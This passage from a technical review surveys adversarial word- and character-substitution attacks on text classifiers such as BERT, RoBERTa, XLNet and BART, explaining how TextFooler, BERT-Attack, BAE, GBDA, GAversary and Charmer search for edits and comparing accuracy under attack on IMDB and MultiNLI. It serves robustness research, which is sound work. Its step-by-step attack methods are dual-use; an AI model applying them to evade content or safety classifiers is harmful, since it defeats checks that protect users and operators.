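| BERT-Attack, BERT, MultiNLI matched (85.1%) | Most influential first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| | Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| | Least influential first | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| PWWS, convolutional network, IMDB (86.6%) | PWWS order | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| | Saliency alone | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| | Reading order | 10.0% | 15.1% |

Only Jin and colleagues held the share of replaced words equal. In the other two experiments, an attack that began with unimportant words could compensate by replacing more of them. Ranking words by importance therefore contributes most to an attack's success when the attacker can change only a few words. When the attacker can change more, ranking mainly reduces the number of changes, which still matters because each additional substitute makes a reader more likely to notice that something is wrong.

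One IMDB review complains about a film at length and gives it "1/10". Replacing words in reading order took 19 changes to make the classifier call the review positive. PWWS needed only one, changing the score to "1/7". This change probably came from an additional rule for names of people, places and other specific things, which lets PWWS replace a name with the most frequent one of the same type that does not occur in training texts with the correct label.

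### Substitutes that fit the sentence

Thesauruses and tables of word vectors list the same synonyms for a word wherever it appears, although many words have several meanings. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "show" and "testify" are near-synonyms in other contexts. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list may offer "broke" for "poor", while a model that reads the whole sentence is more likely to offer "terrible". BAE and BERT-Attack both get substitutes from BERT, which was pretrained to fill in blanked-out words.

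BERT-Attack gives BERT the complete sentence with nothing masked, and takes the K most probable words at each position as candidates. Li and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If the attacker masks "cat", "dog" fits just as well, but leaving "cat" visible keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. It also saves time because one run of BERT supplies the candidates for every position. Li and colleagues measured 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

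Some words are split into several pieces in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT-Attack has to assemble substitutes for them from pieces. A word with t pieces and K candidates for each has Kᵗ possible substitutes. The attack ranks these by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the best K. When it skipped words with several pieces, BERT's accuracy under attack on Yelp reviews was 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

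BERT can also predict a replacement with the opposite meaning, because "good" and "bad" fit equally well into "the food was ___". BERT-Attack therefore uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers. It has no such filter for entailment classifiers, and one of its successful attacks on them changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies".

BAE masks the chosen word and asks BERT to fill the gap, or inserts a mask next to the word and so adds a new one. It takes the 50 most probable words, rejects any that bring the sentence similarity below 0.8 and, for replacements, also requires the same part of speech. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested the options against a BERT classifier for MR with 85.3% clean accuracy:

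| Permitted changes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BAE, replacement only | 44.1% |
| BAE, insertion only | 32.1% |
| BAE, replacement or insertion at each word | 20.3% |
| BAE, replacement followed by insertion | 19.2% |
| TextFooler | 30.7% |

When it only replaced words, BAE was weaker than TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute this to the fact that the classifier and the model that proposes the words started from the same BERT weights, so the proposed words may hardly change the classifier's internal vectors. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT and did better than TextFooler in most of Li and colleagues' tests. On AG News, it left BERT with 10.6% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for TextFooler. Another possible reason is that masking a word produces many candidates with unrelated meanings, most of which the similarity filter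 then rejects.

### Searching many replacements together

All the attacks so far choose the replacement for one word before moving on to the next, so they can miss replacements that work only in combination. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced GBDA, a white-box attack that adjusts all the positions at once. It searches for a probability distribution from which the attacker can draw many altered texts, rather than for a single text.

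The distribution is a table Θ with a row for each token in the text and a column for each piece in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities, and the attacker draws one piece per position. At the start, the original piece has the value 12 or 15 in its row and every other piece has 0. With BERT's 30,000 pieces and a starting value of 15, each token initially has about a 99% chance of staying as it is. GBDA then uses Gumbel-softmax, the same device as in the character-level attack CWBA, so that gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. Over 100 rounds it minimises the average, over texts drawn from the table, of

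L = L_margin + λ₁ · NLL + λ₂ · (1 − R).

L_margin falls to zero once a wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a set amount. NLL is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability, so penalising it leads to more fluent wording. R is BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning by matching each token of the original to the closest token in the altered text. BERTScore compares vectors that depend on the surrounding words, and gives rare tokens more weight. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

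After the search, the attacker draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 3.5%, taking about 20 seconds per text. The attacker can also try the same texts on other models, including models that return only a label.

TextFooler rejects any candidate below its similarity thresholds, but GBDA only penalizes low similarity, and a large enough gain in fooling the classifier can outweigh the penalty. In one MultiNLI hypothesis, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" to "There is varying assigned value …", and BERT's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The new sentence makes a different claim, so the change in prediction may not be an error.

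Evolutionary search is a black-box way to combine replacements. It keeps a population of altered texts, selects those that come closest to fooling the classifier, and combines them to make the next generation. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing (2021)*, one earlier attack took each word at random from either parent text, and another cut each parent at a point and joined a fragment from each. These searches can be very slow. Li and colleagues measured 2,582 seconds per IMDB review for the attack that chose each word at random.

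In June 2026, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, presented a newer version called GAversary. It stores each altered text as a list of changes, so for "green grapes are very tasty" one member of the population might replace word 2 with "apples" and word 4 with "highly". Every member of the first generation has up to five changes. The search then repeats three operations:

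1. Choose parents at random, favouring texts for which the correct label has only a small lead.
2. Combine two parents by copying each of their changes with a probability of one half. If both changed the same word, choose one of the two versions.
3. Add a change to a randomly chosen word. GAversary estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, finds the words with the closest vectors, and keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards an error.

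GAversary's search stops when a text fools the classifier or after a set number of generations. On MR, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. BAE reduced it to 36.5%, and A2T, which ranks words by their gradients, reduced it to 59.8%. GAversary replaced more words than BAE, 20.7% on average compared with 13.7%, and used about twice as many queries.

These results don't establish that evolutionary search is better than replacing words one at a time. GAversary has no part-of-speech filter and no minimum similarity, so some of its advantage over BAE must come from having fewer constraints. In one review, it changed "figures from the real-life story" to "numerals from the real-life story". Singh and colleagues also did not test TextFooler. In Jin and colleagues' tests, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5% while replacing only 16.7% of the words, though with a different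 classifier and different settings.

Differences in settings probably also explain the large gap between two reported results for BAE. Guo and colleagues report that the attack lowers BERT's accuracy on AG News to 13.0%, while Singh and colleagues report 81.6%, although both used TextAttack classifiers with 95.1% clean accuracy.

### Why a synonym can change the prediction

The ranking experiments show that a classifier's decision depends heavily on a few words. Li and colleagues remark that BERT, unlike people, seems to judge long reviews by only a handful of words. This explains why the attacker needs so few changes, but not why a synonym does not have the same effect on the classifier as the original word.

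The usual explanation is that the substitutes are rarer than the words they replace. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples (2020)* counted how often both occurred in the training data. The substitutes were consistently less frequent, and the difference was large in most comparisons. The difference remained after excluding substitutes that never occurred in training, so unknown words alone did not cause it. The explanation is plausible because there is little labelled text. MR has about 9,000 training sentences of some 20 words each, or about 180,000 words, so many English words can appear there only once or twice, if at all. Most of them occur in BERT's pretraining data, but fine-tuning gives BERT little direct evidence about which label they support.

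The rarity of a substitute word does not predict very well whether it will fool the classifier. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples (2022)* compared four automated attacks with substitutions written by people. All five sets used rarer words than the originals, and the human-written set had the smallest gap in frequency. The gap differed significantly between the attacks, but not between attempts that fooled the classifier and attempts that failed. If rarity were the main cause of errors, the successful attempts should have had rarer substitutes. Some of the gap may come from the lists of candidates, because most near-synonyms of a common word are less common than it is.

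A familiar word can also appear in an unfamiliar combination. *Less is More (2023)* found that word-level attacks tend to produce texts with less frequent n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words). In a BERT-Attack example, an excerpt from a positive IMDB review, the only visible change is from "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and BERT labelled the altered review negative. Reviewers often write "highly recommend" but hardly ever "inordinately recommend". "Inordinately" also suggests excess, so the error could come from the rare combination, the word's critical tone, or both.

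Some attacks seem to exploit words' associations with particular labels, although these are harder to measure than word frequency. In one example from Ren and colleagues, changing "funny" to "laughable" made a recurrent network classify a positive review as negative. The two words can mean the same thing, but critics usually use "laughable" as an insult. PWWS uses such associations when it replaces names, picking names that occur only in texts with other labels. Without such a rule, GBDA changed "The European Commission" to "The eurozone Union" and "Turkey" to "Barcelona" in a news item, and the predicted label changed from world news to business. "Eurozone" probably occurs more often in business news, although Guo and colleagues did not test the effect of that word separately.

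Lost or misleading evidence does not explain every case. BAE changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT labelled the new sentence negative. The attack kept all the praise and added more, using common words. The cause may be the slightly unnatural number of adjectives, or a pattern in BERT's training data that has little to do with the words' meaning.

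Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) offer a rival explanation in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, arguing that most of the substitutes are not really synonyms. They combined human ratings of individual replacements with a probability calculation to estimate that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. On this view, the attacks succeed mainly because they give the classifier poor text. They support this by showing that adding similar text to the training data prevents many of the errors. But this training would also give the classifier more examples of rare words and odd combinations, so the result fits the rarity explanation equally well.

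## How far does accuracy fall on IMDB film reviews?

In the first TextFooler experiments, in 2019, Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 IMDB test reviews and reduced its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack therefore succeeded on 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. It replaced 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, and needed about 1,134 queries per review.

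BERT still lost less accuracy than the two older networks in the same experiment. A convolutional network fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% of the words replaced, and a recurrent one fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% replaced. Turning off the sentence-similarity check lowered BERT's accuracy only a little further, to 11.2%, but reduced the share of words replaced to 4.0% and the number of queries to 884.

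### Four attacks on the same classifiers

Comparing kinds of edit requires several attacks on the same models. In 2024, Hou and colleagues ran four attacks on IMDB classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa, and two smaller relatives of BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended versions.

| Model | Clean | DeepWordBug (characters) | TextFooler (words) | PWWS (words) | TextBugger (both) |
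|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3% | 32.8% | 11.8% | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| RoBERTa | 93.3% | 36.5% | 23.7% | 19.5% | 9.4% |
| ALBERT | 92.8% | 36.2% | 21.8% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| DistilBERT | 90.9% | 18.8% | 14.9% | 9.6% | 4.3% |

DeepWordBug lowered every model's accuracy the least. Average accuracy across the four models was 31% under DeepWordBug, 18% under each of the word-level attacks, and 10% under TextBugger. DeepWordBug still made each model misclassify at least 60% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly.

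This doesn't establish that changing characters is weaker than replacing words, because the attacks had different limits. Hou and colleagues capped DeepWordBug at an edit distance of 30 per review, enough to misspell 15 to 30 words. TextFooler could replace any number of words, and each replacement usually takes several character edits. TextFooler's average edit distance was 53 on AG News, where the texts are much shorter, so a cap of 30 would probably have stopped many of its attacks. Charmer, which searches more thoroughly for character edits, also succeeded more often than TextFooler on AG News.

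TextBugger was the most damaging attack on all four models, although its lead over TextFooler against BERT is only half a point, too small to be meaningful if the sample was about 1,000 reviews. Its lead also seems to be specific to IMDB. On AG News, the same study found that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 19.7% and TextBugger only to 31.7%. The difference may come from TextBugger's rule that the altered text must have a similarity score of at least 0.8. Changing a few words alters a larger share of a short news item than of a long review. Jin and colleagues found that the texts TextFooler altered had an average similarity to the originals of 0.86 on IMDB and 0.57 on AG News, so a threshold of 0.8 might block many edits to news items but few to film reviews.

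RoBERTa's advantage over BERT depends on the attack. RoBERTa was 11.9 points more accurate under TextFooler and 3.7 points more accurate under DeepWordBug, but 1.9 points less accurate under TextBugger and 6.9 points less accurate under PWWS. Testing with only TextFooler or only PWWS would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more robust. BERT was also the only one of the four models that lost less accuracy under PWWS than under TextFooler. The table gives one figure per combination, with no measure of variation between training runs, so an unusual BERT classifier could be responsible.

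The two TextFooler results for BERT, 13.6% in 2019 and 11.8% in 2024, are surprisingly close, given that Hou and colleagues used the looser limit on word similarity. Loosening the limit roughly halved ALBERT's accuracy under attack on AG News, but it may matter less on IMDB, because an attacker who finds no close synonym for one word in a long review can try another word. The two studies also used different BERT classifiers and other settings, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

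### What the length of a review changes

A long review gives an attacker many places to edit, but it also tends to repeat its opinion, so each edit removes less of the evidence. Jin and colleagues' results for BERT under TextFooler show both effects. The numbers of replaced words in the table are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the average share of words replaced by the average review length.

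| Benchmark | Average length | Accuracy before and after | Words replaced | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 words | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% (about 3) | 166 |
| AG News | 43 words | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% (about 9) | 357 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 152 words | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% (about 21) | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 words | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% (about 13) | 1,134 |
| Fake News (news articles) | 885 words | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% (about 104) | 4,403 |

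Text length had no consistent effect on accuracy under attack, but it greatly affected how many replacements and queries an attack needed. An IMDB review took about four times as many replacements and seven times as many queries as an MR review. The replacements still made up a much smaller share of the IMDB text, which makes them easier to overlook. Length cannot be the only cause of the difference in replacements, because Yelp reviews needed more than IMDB reviews despite being shorter.

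When the attacker has fewer substitutes to choose from, attacks succeed more often on long reviews than on short ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most five substitutes for each word and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than a quarter of the text. Their own attack succeeded against BERT on 89.9% of IMDB reviews but only 65.0% of MR reviews. With so few substitutes, a 20-word MR review often has no combination of replacements that works, while a 215-word IMDB review usually has at least one.

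Their attack also shows how much TextFooler's simple search misses. It keeps several altered versions of a review at once and repeats these steps:

1. Keep the K versions that come closest to fooling the classifier.
2. Test the words not yet considered, and find the one where a replacement would do the most damage.
3. Try all of that word's substitutes in all K versions, while also keeping the versions that leave the word alone.
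4. Stop if any version fools the classifier.

With the same lists of substitutes, TextFooler succeeded on 71.4% of the IMDB reviews and replaced 8.5% of the words. The new search replaced 2.9%, an average of about 4.5 words per review. BERT's clean accuracy was 92.3%, so the attacks' success rates correspond to about 26% accuracy under TextFooler and 9% under the new search.

Even the stronger search may overlook a smaller change that would have worked. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested every possible combination of up to r replacements in a sample of reviews. If a review has n words and none has more than v options, the number of combinations of r positions and their options is at most

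C(n, r) · vʳ,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r words out of n. For a fixed r, this grows slowly enough with n to make a complete test possible, though not a quick one. Proving that an IMDB review resisted every set of three replacements took an average of about an hour and 47 minutes.

BERT's predictions on 87.3% of the IMDB reviews survived any single replacement, 74.1% survived any two, and 61.5% survived any three. The figures for MR were 80.0%, 60.0% and 43.5%. The longer IMDB reviews were thus somewhat harder to overturn with a given number of changes, but far more fragile relative to their length, since three words are 15% of an average MR review and only 1.4% of an average IMDB review. These guarantees cover only the five listed substitutes, so they might not hold against TextFooler's lists of up to 50. Yang and colleagues also sampled 200 texts per benchmark, but the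 IMDB percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 200, so they may have left out some reviews, perhaps the longest ones.

Successful combinations are rare among all the possible ones. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random combinations for each text, replacing up to a quarter of its words, and measured how often BERT kept the correct label. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the sample size N needed to estimate this share to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

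N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

N must be at least 4,794 to keep the error within 2.5 percentage points with a probability of 99.5%, so 5,000 is enough. For 90.7% of the IMDB reviews, BERT classified more than 90% of the random versions correctly. Most of these versions probably contained many more replacements than the attack needed, because there are far more ways to change many words than to change a few.

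An attacker can overturn nearly 90% of BERT's correct predictions, even though random substitutes rarely affect them. But random synonyms roughly halved the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' convolutional IMDB classifier. That classifier was not pretrained as BERT was, and its synonyms came from WordNet without the additional word-vector filter that Yang and colleagues used. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

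### When the attacker has few queries

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six benchmarks, with a limit of 500 queries per text, and collected over 1.5 million successful adversarial examples. The table compares the attacks' success rates on IMDB and on the short sentences of SST-2, with the three models combined. It includes VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking characters, and a particle-swarm attack, which keeps a group of altered texts and moves each towards the most successful ones found so far.

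| Attack | Kind of edit | SST-2 (19 words on average) | IMDB (231 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Characters | 63% | 88% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 79% | 74% |
| Best single edit, repeated | Characters | 59% | 19% |
| TextBugger, OpenAttack version | Both | 65% | 79% |
| TextBugger, TextAttack version | Both | 68% | 57% |
| TextFooler | Words | 94% | 51% |
| BAE | Words | 68% | 36% |
| Particle swarm | Words | 72% | 27% |

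DeepWordBug and TextFooler rank in the opposite order on IMDB from the one Hou and colleagues found, probably because of the query limit. Ranking the words of a 231-word review takes about 231 queries, which leaves fewer than 270 for the edits. DeepWordBug needs few queries per misspelling, whereas TextFooler may test dozens of substitutes for each word. In Hou and colleagues' AG News experiments, DeepWordBug averaged 104 queries against BERT and TextFooler averaged 335. Character-level attacks can therefore be the greater threat to long texts when queries are limited, even if they do less damage than word-level attacks otherwise.

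The 500-query limit probably also explains much of the particle-swarm attack's poor result. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 87.1% for a version of this attack against BERT on IMDB, compared with 27% here. Across all six benchmarks, DeepWordBug succeeded on most texts shorter than 500 words, but DeepWordBug, TextFooler and several other attacks failed on texts longer than 1,000 words. An attack that uses one query per word to rank the words reaches the limit on such a text before it makes any edits.

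An attack's success rate also depends on the software used to run it. On IMDB, TextAttack's version of TextBugger had a success rate of 57%, while the version from OpenAttack, a similar library, reached 79%. The OpenAttack version had access to the victim model's gradients, and Asthana and colleagues note that OpenAttack's methods changed more words than TextAttack's. VIPER, which had the highest success rate on IMDB, also came from OpenAttack.

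Unusually, the classifiers in this study read at most 128 tokens of each IMDB review, roughly half of an average one. This probably explains why BERT's clean accuracy was only 87.0%, about five points lower than in the other studies. It also makes the query limit stricter in practice, because an attacker wastes queries testing words the classifier never reads.

Transfer between models was weak on IMDB. Jin and colleagues tested each model on reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the others. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of those made against the convolutional network and 87.9% of those made against the recurrent one. The convolutional and recurrent networks correctly classified 84.1% and 85.1%, respectively, of those made against BERT. These results don't support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that examples made against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best. The largest effect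 came from examples made against the recurrent network, which reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 74.9%.

### XLNet and BART

Of these four groups, only Asthana and colleagues attacked XLNet. Its clean accuracy on IMDB was 90.1%, close to RoBERTa's 90.7%, but they report IMDB success rates only for all three models combined. Over all six benchmarks and twelve attacks, 61% of the attempts against XLNet succeeded, compared with 63% for BERT and 66% for RoBERTa. This is weak evidence that XLNet is slightly harder to fool. The other five benchmarks consist of much shorter texts, mostly tweets and online comments, so the models could easily rank differently on IMDB.

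None of the four studies attacked BART on IMDB. RoBERTa's results are a poor guide to BART's, even though the two models share a tokenizer and pretraining text, because similar models can differ in accuracy under the same attack. DeepWordBug reduced DistilBERT's accuracy to 18.8% and BERT's to 32.8%, although DistilBERT uses BERT's tokenizer and learned from BERT's outputs.

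## How far does accuracy fall on MultiNLI sentence pairs?

In the 2019 tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 9.6% on the matched MultiNLI set and from 82.1% to 8.3% on the mismatched set. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The attack changed about 15% of the words, or fewer than two in a hypothesis of 11 or 12 words, and needed 78 queries per matched pair and 86 per mismatched pair. IMDB reviews took far more replacements and queries, and BERT's accuracy after the attack was slightly higher on them.

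BERT's pretraining gave it almost no additional protection against TextFooler on MultiNLI. On the matched set, the attack overturned 89% of BERT's correct predictions, compared with 90% for ESIM and 91% for InferSent, two older entailment networks that were much less accurate than BERT on unaltered pairs. The gap was wider on IMDB, where TextFooler overturned 85% of BERT's correct predictions and almost all of those made by the two older networks tested there.

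The sentence-similarity check did little to restrict the attacker. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only from 9.6% to 7.9%, and the average similarity score of the altered texts only from 0.57 to 0.56. Jin and colleagues explain that the Universal Sentence Encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences shorter than 20 tokens.

### Both kinds of edit on the same classifiers

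In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran character-level and word-level attacks on the same BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, using the first 1,000 matched pairs and altering only the hypothesis. The accuracy figures in the table are inferred from the attacks' success rates. These rates suggest clean accuracy of 84.0% for BERT and 88.0% for RoBERTa. Six of the eight BERT rates below 100% match a whole number of successes out of 840 correct predictions, and five of the seven RoBERTa rates below 100% match a whole number out of 880.

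| Attack | Kind of edit | Success, BERT | Accuracy left, BERT | Success, RoBERTa | Accuracy left, RoBERTa | Average edit distance, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single edit, repeated | Characters | 57.6% | 35.6% | 52.8% | 41.5% | 1.3 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 84.9% | 12.7% | 78.4% | 19.0% | 2.3 |
| Charmer | Characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.1 |
| TextBugger | Both | 85.4% | 12.3% | 86.4% | 12.0% | 4.2 |
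| BAE | Words | 70.0% | 25.2% | 67.4% | 28.7% | 6.5 |
| TextFooler | Words | 92.3% | 6.5% | 90.2% | 8.6% | 9.8 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 92.4% | 6.4% | 97.6% | 2.1% | 7.0 |

Neither character-level nor word-level edits consistently lowered accuracy more. The word-level attacks TextFooler and BERT-Attack lowered it more than the character-level DeepWordBug, but Charmer, also a character-level attack, lowered it more than any of them. The attacks differed most clearly in how much text they changed, with TextFooler's average edit distance more than eight times Charmer's.

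Charmer needed an average of 1.14 character edits to fool BERT. Every successful attack makes at least one edit, so at least 85% of them changed, added or deleted only one character in the hypothesis. An attacker limited to a single character could therefore cut BERT's accuracy to about 13% or less. RoBERTa was almost as fragile, with an average of 1.17 edits.

The older search that repeatedly makes the best single edit succeeded on only 57.6% of the pairs, mostly because of its strict rules on edits. Charmer does not follow those rules, so some of its edits may turn one real word into another, such as "not" into "now", and change the correct answer.

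RoBERTa kept about six points more accuracy than BERT under DeepWordBug, a larger gap than chance would explain with 1,000 pairs. Its two-point lead under TextFooler could be due to chance, and under BERT-Attack it was four points less accurate than BERT. As on IMDB, which model looks more robust depends on the attack.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 6.5% in these tests and to 9.6% in Jin and colleagues' tests. The newer study used TextAttack's classifiers and default settings, which probably included the looser limit on word similarity. Either the classifiers or the settings could explain the three-point gap.

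### XLNet and attacks without feedback

Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021), in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, attacked XLNet alongside BERT. They wanted an attack that would work on a service that allows few queries, so their method writes all its altered texts before it contacts the victim model:

1. Train a separate, smaller network on fewer than 10,000 examples from the same task. Use its attention weights, which show how much each word contributes to its decision, to choose the most important words.
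2. List up to 25 similar words for each chosen word, using the same adjusted word vectors as TextFooler, and form 600 random combinations of replacements.
3. Keep the 350 texts that the separate network finds most probable. From these, keep the 20 closest in meaning to the original.
4. Submit the 20 texts to the victim model. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels any of them.

A character-level version uses the separate network's gradients to choose two characters in each important word. It replaces them with random characters, including digits and symbols, and does not check similarity. The table gives accuracy on the matched set, calculated as clean accuracy minus the largest losses that Chauhan and colleagues report.

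| Permitted changes | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Two characters in one word | 39.8% | 41.2% |
| Two characters in each of two words | 32.9% | 34.7% |
| Two characters in each of three words | 23.8% | 28.1% |
| Up to three words replaced | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Up to four words replaced | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Up to five words replaced | 12.4% | 14.0% |

XLNet was one to four points more accurate than BERT after the attacks, but it was also two points more accurate before them. On the mismatched set, where their clean accuracy was almost equal, they were within two points of each other after every attack. These results give no clear sign that XLNet is more robust than BERT on MultiNLI.

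When the attacker could alter three words, changing two characters in each lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the words. Some of the loss from replacements may not reflect real errors by the classifier, since human judges gave the original label to only 80% of the MultiNLI texts they checked.

TextFooler did much worse with the same limits of three words and 20 texts, leaving BERT with 56.1% accuracy and XLNet with 58.1%. It uses about 11 of its 20 queries just to rank the words of an average hypothesis. A strict query limit would therefore help against TextFooler, but much less against an attacker who has prepared the texts in advance.

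Chauhan and colleagues claim that their method lowers BERT's accuracy by more than 15 times as much as the older attacks do. That figure averages the loss over all 20 texts for each pair, which understates TextFooler's effect because most of its queries are intermediate steps. If a pair counts as lost when any of its 20 texts fools BERT, the new method lowers accuracy by 56.7 points, about twice TextFooler's 26.6.

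### BART and a fixed set of altered examples

The evidence for BART comes from a fixed set of altered pairs that researchers had prepared using other models. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, AdvGLUE, which draws on several language benchmarks, including MultiNLI. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) later tested a large BART, already fine-tuned for textual entailment, on 121 MultiNLI pairs from AdvGLUE.

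BART has a reported "attack success rate" of 58.7%, but the same column lists 66.7% for random guessing. Guessing among three labels is wrong two times in three, so the column appears to show a plain error rate. On that reading, BART classified 50 of the 121 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 41.3%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 90% on the full benchmark. With only 121 pairs, the margin of error is almost plus or minus nine points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

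A fresh attack on BART would search for edits that fool BART itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues searched for edits that fooled BERT, RoBERTa or a combination of several RoBERTa classifiers. They kept a machine-altered text only if it also fooled the other two and passed filters for the amount of change and for human agreement on the label. Let f be BART, y the correct label of a pair x, and A_f(x) the text that an attacker produces by querying f. Let g be one of the models used to build the set. A fresh attack measures

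P(f(A_f(x)) = y)

over all pairs. The fixed set instead estimates

P(f(A_g(x)) = y | A_g(x) fooled g and passed the filters).

BART's 41.3% could be higher or lower than its accuracy under a fresh attack. The attacker never targeted BART, so many of the edits may miss its particular weaknesses, which raises its accuracy. But the set leaves out pairs on which the original attack failed, and these are probably easier for BART too, so leaving them out lowers its accuracy.

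Altered texts are often less effective against a classifier other than the one they were made to fool, even one of the same design. Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa again from different random starting points and tested them on AdvGLUE's matched MultiNLI pairs. The new RoBERTa classified 50.8% of the pairs correctly and the new BERT 28.7%. All the machine-altered texts that passed the filters had fooled the earlier versions of both models.

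Attacks still seem to transfer between models better on entailment than on film reviews. Jin and colleagues tested transfer on SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI. BERT correctly classified 67.7% of the texts that TextFooler altered to fool InferSent and 59.3% of those it altered to fool ESIM. On IMDB, BERT correctly classified 88% to 90% of the texts altered to fool other networks.

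Also, only part of AdvGLUE tests changed characters and replaced words. Of the 1,864 MultiNLI pairs in its test set, 402 contain typos made by TextBugger and 472 contain other word-level changes, some of them mixed with typos. The remaining 990 contain reworded sentences or irrelevant additions, or were written by people or made from templates. The 121 pairs given to BART come from a smaller public portion. If that portion has the same mixture, only about 57 of the 121 test character-level or word-level changes.

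BART's 41.3% lies between the scores of BERT and RoBERTa, but it comes from a different study, so it doesn't show that BART ranks between them. Both studies tested the large version of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. It scored 58.4% on the matched test pairs but only 35.5% on the 121 public ones. The choice of pairs, the fine-tuning or both must account for this 23-point gap.

A fixed set lets researchers test every model on exactly the same text and reuse that text on later models, as *DecodingTrust* (2023) did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the set can become outdated, because its examples exploit weaknesses of the models available when it was made.

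### Random typos

Random typos reduce the accuracy of MultiNLI classifiers far less than typos chosen to mislead them. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) tested the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the altered pairs that Naik and colleagues made in 2018. Some of these pairs contain random typos, and others contain an added statement that is always true, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the matched set.

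| Change to the pair | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| One random typo in the hypothesis | 79.5% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 83.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| "and true is true" added once to the hypothesis | 61.2% | 71.0% | 64.3% |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 57.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% |

The typos lowered the three models' accuracy by 4.7 to 6.5 points on the matched set and by 4.0 to 6.3 points on the mismatched set. Aspillaga and colleagues describe the loss as 2 to 5 points, which understates their own figures. The loss is still much smaller than the 23 points that one of the older networks lost with the same typos.

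Charmer left a smaller BERT with no correct answers, although its typical edit is no larger than one of these typos. The difference comes from the number of attempts. The random test tries one typo per pair and turns about one in 13 of BERT's correct predictions into errors. For a 60-character hypothesis and a 60-character alphabet, Charmer tests about 1,300 altered versions to choose one edit, and it succeeds if any of them causes an error.

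The character-level attack of Chauhan and colleagues falls between these extremes. When it changed two characters in one important word, BERT's accuracy was 61.8% under a typical attempt and 39.8% under the best of 20 attempts. The additional attempts would probably have lowered accuracy further if they had not all changed the same two characters.

### Why so few edits are enough

Models are easier to fool on MultiNLI partly because its texts are short. An 11-word hypothesis rarely repeats information as a long review does, so attacks that often failed on longer texts succeed here. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, BERT-Attack fooled BERT on 29.9% of AG News texts and 92.4% of MultiNLI pairs, while BAE's success rate rose from 17.1% to 70.0%.

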